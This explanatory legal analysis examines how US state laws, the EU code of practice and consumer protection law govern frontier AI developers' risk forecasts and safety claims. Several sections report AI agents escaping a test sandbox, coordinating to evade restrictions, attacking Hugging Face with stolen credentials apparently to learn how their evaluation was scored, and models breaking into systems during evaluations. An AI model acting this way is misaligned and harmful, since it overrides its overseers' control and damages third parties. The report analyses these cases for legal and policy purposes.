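In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that a county had no duty to warn a neighborhood about a violent boy it had released, who had said he would kill a young child there. He had not said which child, and within a day of his release he killed a five-year-old. The court thought that parents who received such general warnings about every dangerous person released would soon stop taking extra precautions.

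The same reasoning applies more strongly to a forecast of harm to everyone. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity has reached a very large audience, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which flaw to fix or a parent know what to watch for. If every developer notified the public of every danger it foresaw, people would ignore all the notices, including the few they could use.

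Justice Mathew Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented in *Thompson*, arguing that the county could at least have warned the boy's mother, who was going to look after him. Warning someone who can control the danger can prevent harm even if the victim is never warned.

Governments and infrastructure operators are often in that position. A power company can isolate its control systems, and a health agency can watch for unusual outbreaks. Ball argues that overseeing frontier developers gives the state a "preview" of capabilities that many more people will soon have. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, so an early warning could give an agency months to prepare.

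Tort law sometimes lets a company warn an intermediary instead of the person at risk. Drug companies, for example, usually warn doctors instead of patients because doctors decide what to prescribe. But this rule only changes who must receive a warning that the company already owes to patients, and no court appears to have used it to make a company send its forecasts to a government. Judges also decide these cases after someone has been hurt, and must guess what an official would have done with the information. A legislature can decide in advance who must receive a forecast, what it must contain and when it is due.

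## What must developers report under laws written for frontier AI?

California law specifies who must receive a frontier developer's risk assessments and roughly when, but it lets the developer decide most of what they contain. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

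The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

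A chatbot that leads 50 users a year to harm themselves in separate incidents falls outside this definition, and so does a shooting on the scale of Tumbler Ridge. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage. SB 53 sets no minimum probability, so a developer can't tell from the text whether a 0.1% chance of disaster is "material".

### What developers must publish and report in California

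A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could still reword a threshold, as Anthropic did with the biological weapons threshold in its safety policy, but it would have to explain why.

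The developer must also comply with its framework, which can make forecasting a legal obligation. If the framework takes expected capabilities into account, as Anthropic's safety policy does for research speed, the developer would have to make predictions to apply it. A framework that promised only tests of finished models would not require predictions.

A developer must publish a transparency report each time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators in the report. This duty applies only when a developer makes a model available to others, so an internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2 doesn't need a report.

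A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets in writing. The law prescribes no method for these assessments. If a developer made no assessment during the quarter, it seems to have nothing to summarize, though it may have violated its own framework.

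Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if they cause harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

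A forecast is therefore never an incident by itself, and some failures that did happen aren't incidents either. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report its models' break-ins during evaluations, because the break-ins are not known to have injured anyone or to have involved deceiving the company.

### Why internal-use assessments are confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose their assessments of internal models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added an exception to the ban on misleading statements.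 The committee described the resulting bill as "very light-touch".

The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that these assessments could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a reasonable concern, since an assessment of how someone might steal an unreleased model would be useful to a thief. But the public now learns less about unreleased models than about released ones, even though a company's most capable model may be unreleased. Journalists and investors also can't compare the confidential summary with the company's public statements.

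The state may struggle to make that comparison too. SB 53 expressly lets the Office of Emergency Services share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it has no matching provision for internal-use summaries. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's ban on misleading statements, and the attorney general may not routinely see the summaries that could reveal a violation.

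### The ban on misleading statements

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework.

In some respects this ban is stricter than securities law. The state doesn't have to show that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or lost money. It doesn't have to prove scienter either, although the law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a chief executive sincerely tells reporters that catastrophic risk is low without asking her safety team, she has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably. Under Rule 10b-5, she might escape liability for lack of scienter.

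An internal forecast could defeat the exception in two ways. If the person who made the statement had read a forecast that contradicted it, that would be evidence of bad faith. If her own staff had prepared such a forecast and she had never asked for it, that would suggest she was careless.

A developer can still decline to discuss a forecast, because silence is not a statement. But if it leaves a risk assessment out of a required transparency report, the state can penalize the developer for publishing a document that doesn't comply.

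SB 53 doesn't define "materially", and courts can't simply borrow the reasonable-investor test from securities law, because the statute protects the public. It is also unclear how directly a statement must concern catastrophe. In August, Anthropic claimed that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", without mentioning catastrophe. The attorney general could argue that the claim concerned the company's management of catastrophic risk, because Anthropic uses a twofold speedup as a safety threshold. Anthropic could reply that the claim was about productivity and was reasonable because it matched the company's central estimate.

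The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that repeated a misleading reassurance in 20 interviews might face a maximum of $1 million or $20 million. Smaller frontier developers must obey the ban too, but the penalty provision covers only large ones.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

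In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required misalignment safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

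OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

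California prescribes no safeguards of its own, so the complaint depends on what OpenAI had promised. If the framework meant what the Midas Project said, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading might not help it, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements, not a failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI's reading was right, the remaining question is whether indirect tests provided as much evidence as the framework required to rule out long-range autonomy.

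The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the complaint, and nobody else can seek the penalty. California's November suit against OpenAI concerns a different event, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### New York and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, ban on misleading statements and good-faith exception.

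New York will be stricter about timing. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They will also have to send internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, and unlike in California, they will need the regulator's agreement to use another schedule. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

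The biggest difference between New York's law and California's may be the New York office's power to write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California gave its agency no broad rulemaking power. New York's office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It could probably require developers to submit forecasts of future capabilities, or to publish more about internal models, without a new statute.

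Connecticut's governor signed Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Its frontier AI provisions mostly concern employees. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), large frontier developers must, by January 1, 2027, give staff who work on serious AI risks a way to report a danger anonymously. The developer must send these reports, and its updates on them, to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing in a report, the developer must not show it to that director.

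California already has a very similar requirement, so Connecticut's adds little for a company covered by both. Neither state requires the company to send its own risk assessments to the board through this channel, so a forecast reaches the directors this way only if an employee reports it. Connecticut does not require the company to send anything to the state or the public. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation.

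Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike California's and New York's, omits a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An employee who fears that a model will escape could use the channel only by connecting the escape to another listed danger, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

### The EU's request for timelines

None of these state laws expressly requires a company to predict when it will build a more dangerous model, but the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) does. The code sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission calls it a "voluntary tool" (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta refused to.

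Signatories must divide each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the current model has not reached. Their safety frameworks must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. This explicitly requires an internal risk forecast, and a company with tiers for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would need a separate estimate for each.

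A signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and forecasts produced with other developers. That could improve the estimate but could also let a company rely on an industry average when its own staff expect the capability sooner. A company might satisfy the wording with a range of six months to five years, which would give the regulator very little information, though the company would still have to justify the range. METR (2025) included a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers" in a sample framework based on the code.

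Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it. They must reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, and consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months.

The code requires other forecasts too. Before selling a model in the EU, a signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each major harm, but it can use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. In its report on the model, the signatory must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the risk would stop being acceptable, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ. The AI Office receives this report almost entirely unredacted. The public receives a summary if one is needed to assess or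 reduce the risk, and the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The code also treats information about future plans as confidential and "subject to change", so a developer that predicts it will reach a capability in March but reaches it in January has not necessarily misled the AI Office.

Its coverage of internal models is weaker. A developer must finish its full model report by the time it puts a model on the market, so it might never submit one for a model like Model 2. The AI Office would have to learn about that model from the timelines in the framework or from reports on the company's other products.

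Incident reporting is broader in Europe than in California. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody was hurt, so they might have to report break-ins like those by Anthropic's models.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in August 2027 for older ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from Malta's data protection regulator (IDPC). The act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the act, not the code of practice, so a developer that omits its timelines could try to show that it manages risk adequately another way.

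| Law | Must the developer forecast? | Who receives the result? | Is it public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It must assess catastrophic risk, but need not predict future capabilities unless its framework promises this | The public at release; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Release summaries are; internal-use summaries are not | $1 million per violation |
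| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, but the regulator can add requirements | The public at release; the Department of Financial Services for internal use | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Connecticut's S.B. 5 | No | Officers and directors receive employees' reports | No | $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, through the code | Signatories must estimate when they will reach higher risk tiers | The European AI Office | In summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

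### A dangerous capability within six months

Suppose Corvane is a large frontier developer that has signed the EU code. On July 1, its safety team concludes that its next model will probably be able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon by the end of the year.

Corvane doesn't have to tell California that day, because nothing has happened that would count as an incident and it doesn't owe a transparency report until it releases the model. If the team considered how an employee might misuse the model before release, Corvane's next confidential summary should cover that risk. If the team considered only what customers might do after release, the risk doesn't result from internal use, and Corvane can probably leave the finding out.

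Even if the finding belongs in the summary, the state may learn of it late. If Corvane sent its last summary on June 30, the next is due at the end of September, halfway through the six months. If summaries were due every six months, the state might not receive the next one until about the time the capability appears.

SB 53 also limits what Corvane can say in public. Corvane could truthfully state that its current models can't help anyone build a biological weapon. But it would probably violate the law if it added that its safeguards would be ready long before anyone needed them, even though its own staff didn't expect to finish them until the following spring.

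If the RAISE Act were in force, New York would receive much the same summary and could pass it to other agencies. Under Connecticut's law, the finding would reach Corvane's directors only if a member of the safety team believed the company's activities posed "a specific and substantial danger" and reported it.

In the EU, Corvane's duty depends on what it has already predicted. If its framework puts the next biological tier two years away, the estimate is out of date and Corvane must revise it. It would then have to send the AI Office the new date within five business days of approving the revision, though the code sets no fixed deadline for the approval. If the framework already gives a range of six to 12 months, Corvane may not need to change anything. Reaching the tier wouldn't automatically prevent a release, but Corvane would have to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.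 If it could foresee that they soon would not, it would have to fix the problem before proceeding.

### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. The administration would have to persuade a court that existing federal law or the Constitution overrides the statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new law. The White House has since asked Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development.

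In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. An AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

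*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted a draft Senate bill to override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. A federal regulator with that power would have reason to ask for developers' risk forecasts, since it would need to know that a model was dangerous before the developer released it.

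Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026, so SB 53 still applies and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January. Both laws let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident reports, but not in place of its internal-use summaries. If Congress overrode these state laws without replacing the summaries, developers could lose their only regular duty to tell an American government about the catastrophic risks of models they have not released.

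## Can states and the FTC act on a gap between internal warnings and safety claims?

State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a developer whose safety claims mislead consumers, even without a statute about AI. Florida and California sued OpenAI under general consumer protection laws in 2026. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Every state has a similar law, and many follow the FTC's approach.

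Under a 1983 FTC policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC usually presumes that safety claims are material.

Deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act is much easier to prove than securities fraud. It doesn't require anyone to have bought shares, so Section 5 applies to OpenAI whether or not the company is listed. The FTC also doesn't have to show that any particular person relied on the claim or that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a claim can be deceptive even if an executive sincerely believes it.

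The FTC's remedies are limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds for consumers. States can often seek penalties for a first violation.

### Silence about a rare danger

In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC dealt with a company's silence about a known danger. When farmers opened the fuel caps on the company's gasoline tractors, hot fuel sometimes shot out and caught fire. The company had known about the problem for years. It had sold more than a million of the tractors, and the fires had seriously burned about a dozen people, killing at least one.

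The FTC held that silence about such a rare danger was not deceptive, because people who buy a tractor have no particular belief about remote hazards. But it found the silence unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Farmers could not guard against a danger they didn't know about, and a warning would have cost the company little.

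Corvane is in a similar position if its staff expect its chatbot to lead 50 of its 50 million users to seriously harm themselves each year. Saying nothing about the risk may be unfair but is probably not deceptive. Advertising the chatbot as having "no risk of dependency" would contradict the company's forecast. "Safe for adults" is a harder case, because people call many things safe that hurt one user in a million.

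### Evidence before the claim

Companies must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when they make it. The FTC adopted this rule in *Pfizer* (1972), a case about a sunburn treatment. How much evidence a company needs depends partly on how much damage a false claim could do and what experts in the field would consider enough. A company that makes a claim without evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true.

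The FTC already applies the rule to AI. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate in independent testing.

The FTC's requirement that companies have a reasonable basis for objective claims to customers could make weak reasoning a violation in itself. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. An investor suing for fraud would still have to prove intent to deceive or recklessness, whereas the FTC could argue that Anthropic lacked a reasonable basis for the conclusion. The FTC would first have to show that the conclusion was an objective claim aimed at customers, which may be difficult because it appeared in a technical risk report rather than an advertisement. The FTC does not appear to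 have applied this requirement to an estimate of catastrophic risk.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to help each other get around their restrictions, and about 700 joined the attack. According to the state's court filing, as reported in *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026), Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks repairing the damage. METR, which investigated the attack, found that the agents' main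 motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes secure enough to contain them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the related allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for.

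Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and that it deliberately removed safeguards from the experimental versions. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Whether OpenAI's staff ignored the signs or missed them would matter to an investor suing for fraud, because only ignoring them clearly suggests scienter. For a consumer protection claim, either could show that the promise of constant oversight was misleading.

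According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives the number as 28.

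The total doesn't indicate how serious each incident was. The complaint describes some serious ones, including unauthorized access to foreign government databases holding health information and an attack that gave agents administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. If OpenAI discovered most of the incidents while reviewing its records after July, they reveal little about what it knew when it gave its assurances, though they would still be good evidence that its monitoring didn't work.

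Forecasts matter less in the case. Bonta notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he quotes current and former employees on the "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term." These warnings help him argue that the attack was foreseeable. But OpenAI can't have concealed warnings it gave publicly, and the deception claim depends mainly on whether the promised monitoring existed.

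OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

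### Why not use SB 53?

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state does not appear to rely on SB 53, since the complaint's caption does not cite it and news accounts mention no claim under it. Bonta could still bring SB 53 into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the word "unlawful" lets the state base a claim on a violation of another statute.

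The older Unfair Competition Law has several advantages for him over SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Under SB 53, he would have to connect OpenAI's assurances to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that it had made them reasonably and in good faith. Neither point limits a claim under the older law.

It may also bring larger penalties. Headwaters Wire reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 200 violations would total $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. Courts can count each deceptive communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The company had known of serious complications but left them out of material for doctors and patients. The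 penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications, and the state didn't have to prove that any of them had injured a patient.

Other states are considering similar claims. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states told OpenAI that the attack may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. The states demanded that the company preserve all potentially relevant documents and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct.

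### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims: four for unfair and deceptive practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

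According to Fortune (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier told a news conference that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. The main allegation in his *Complaint* (2026) is slightly different. It alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew of ChatGPT's dangers and ignored them. Its most detailed example is the 2024 release of GPT-4o. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day and evaluated the model for one week instead of several months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

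Florida also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling advanced AI, but gave it only 1% to 2%. The team's leader, Jan Leike, allegedly told the board that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first and safety third.

Many of these allegations come from news reports and former employees, not from documents that Florida obtained. They also contain no estimate of how likely ChatGPT was to harm anyone. The staff who wanted more time were complaining that OpenAI didn't yet know how dangerous the model was. That complaint may be enough for one of Florida's deception claims, that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. If a week of testing was too short, OpenAI's statement was misleading whatever the tests found.

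Florida also objects to the advertising line "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." As evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, it cites a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI could respond that the report disclosed the danger, but few parents read technical reports, and a warning published elsewhere usually doesn't correct a misleading advertisement.

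Florida can establish a deceptive practice without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, but the company's knowledge affects the penalty. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, meaning one in which the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The alleged internal warnings would help prove willfulness.

At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbots, according to Boone. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

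### The FTC's demands

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

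The FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law. But unlike investors, it can demand internal documents before it sues, so it could compare a developer's forecasts with the developer's public claims and then decide whether to bring a case. State attorneys general have similar powers, although Bonta's dispute with OpenAI shows that a company may resist.

### How might developers defend themselves?

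Consumer protection law, like securities law, allows for puffery. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably too vague to be deceptive, but a promise of continuous monitoring is much easier to check. OpenAI might reply that its Preparedness Framework set out goals, not guarantees. Whether that defense works will depend on the framework's exact wording and on what the company told customers about it.

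A better defense to California's deception claim is that OpenAI's safety claims didn't matter to consumers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals probably didn't choose it because of how OpenAI contains experimental models. The FTC's presumption that safety claims matter to consumers fits claims about a product's danger to its buyers better than claims about its danger to other companies, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on whether it believed OpenAI's assurances. The state could answer that businesses care whether OpenAI can control its models because they give those models access to sensitive systems. It could also argue that the testing was unfair, which doesn't require showing that anyone was misled.

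OpenAI can't defeat either state's deceptive practices claim just by showing that no customer relied on its statements. That defense works better against private plaintiffs, who in California must have lost money or property and, in a misrepresentation case, must have relied on the misrepresentation.

The nuisance claims are less certain. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as using a road. States have tried to extend the idea to dangerous products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company had no control over the drugs after it sold them.

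OpenAI would struggle to use that argument in California, because it was running the agents itself. It could argue instead that an attack on one company's servers doesn't interfere with a public right. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Bonta points to a wider danger to power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. A judge would have to decide how much of that danger is real rather than speculative, so internal forecasts could matter more to this claim than to the deception claim.

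Florida's nuisance claim is closer to the opioid case because it concerns what people did after using a product. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change it at any time, so it has far more control over ChatGPT than a drug company has over pills it has already sold.

### Can a state make a developer publish a forecast?

The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and California courts define commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim over Nike's letters and press releases defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court held that factual statements a company makes to potential customers about its own operations can be commercial speech even when they concern a public controversy. A developer's blog post about its safety testing could qualify for the same reason.

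Forcing a company to speak is harder to justify. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply a stricter test to other compelled speech.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept part of a California child safety law on hold. That part would have required online companies to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about potential harm and act as censors for the state. The court didn't think the reports' confidentiality removed the constitutional problem.

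A developer could use this ruling to challenge a law that required it to forecast catastrophic risks, even if the law kept the forecast secret. The state would answer that the children's law was aimed at lawful expression, while a forecast about biological weapons or escaped agents concerns what a product can physically help to do. The difference is substantial, but no court appears to have ruled on whether it matters for AI risk forecasts.

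The closest AI case concerns training data. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish summaries of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, covering 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin (2026). xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law, arguing in part that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute also says the state would probably enforce the law through the Unfair Competition Law.

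A federal trial court refused to block the training data law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The Open Markets Institute, an antitrust advocacy group, has joined a brief supporting California in the appeal. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also brought a constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI Act in April 2026.

Even if California wins the appeal, the ruling may not extend to forecasts, because the chance of a disaster is a judgment that experts dispute rather than a fact like what data a company used. A state would have a stronger case if it asked only for estimates a developer had already made, since what the developer's safety team wrote down is also a fact. The developer could still object that disclosing an estimate would reveal trade secrets, particularly if it shows how quickly the company's research is advancing.

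## Why might a duty to disclose lead a company to forecast less?

If a law covers only the estimates a company has already made, the company can avoid disclosure by not making any. Economists have modeled this problem for decades, mostly for sellers who could study whether their products are dangerous. In some models, a duty to disclose discourages such studies. It can also make ignorance more profitable, because buyers have more reason to believe that a silent company really doesn't know whether its product is dangerous.

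### A $5 study

Suppose a product sells for $100 if buyers know it is safe, $60 if they know it is dangerous and $90 if nobody knows. It has a 25% chance of being dangerous. The company can pay $5 to find out for certain, but it can't make the product safer.

If the company must disclose what it finds, it earns an average of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 − 5 = $85 by studying. It therefore chooses not to study, which earns it $90 because buyers take a law-abiding company's silence to mean that it doesn't know.

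If disclosure is voluntary and buyers still assume that a silent company hasn't studied the risk, the company can announce good news and keep quiet about bad news. Studying then yields 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 90 − 5 = $92.50, which is more than the $90 it would get without studying, so every company studies.

If every company studies its product and the safe ones say so, buyers will eventually realize that any product not announced as safe is dangerous, and they will pay only $60 for it. A company that studies still earns $85 on average, but one that doesn't gets only $60 because it can't prove that it never studied its product. Companies therefore keep studying, even though they would earn $5 more on average if none of them did.

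In this example, the duty to disclose lets a company that hasn't studied its risks charge $90, because buyers don't suspect it of hiding something. Without the duty they would, and the company would have to study the risks to dispel their suspicion.

### When some companies can hide among others

The example assumes that every company can study for $5. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) assumes that the cost varies and that only the company itself knows its cost. Companies whose studies would be expensive don't do them, so a company that has found a danger can stay silent and be mistaken for one of these.

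Suppose a study would cost $5 for each of 100 companies and $20 for each of another 100. Under voluntary disclosure, only the first group does the studies, and 25 of its companies find a danger and say nothing. Buyers can't tell these 25 companies from the 100 that did no study. Since a dangerous product is worth $60 to buyers and an unstudied one is worth $90 on average, they will pay any silent company (100 × 90 + 25 × 60) ÷ 125 = $84. The dangerous products therefore sell for $24 more than they would if buyers knew about the danger, and the companies that did no study lose $6 each.

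Polinsky and Shavell also assume that:

- Each company makes a different product and starts out knowing no more about its danger than buyers do.
- A company that studies learns the exact expected harm and can prove it, but no company can prove its ignorance.
- Buyers suffer all the harm and draw rational conclusions from silence.
- The government can't control how much companies study, but it has at least some chance of finding out what they know.

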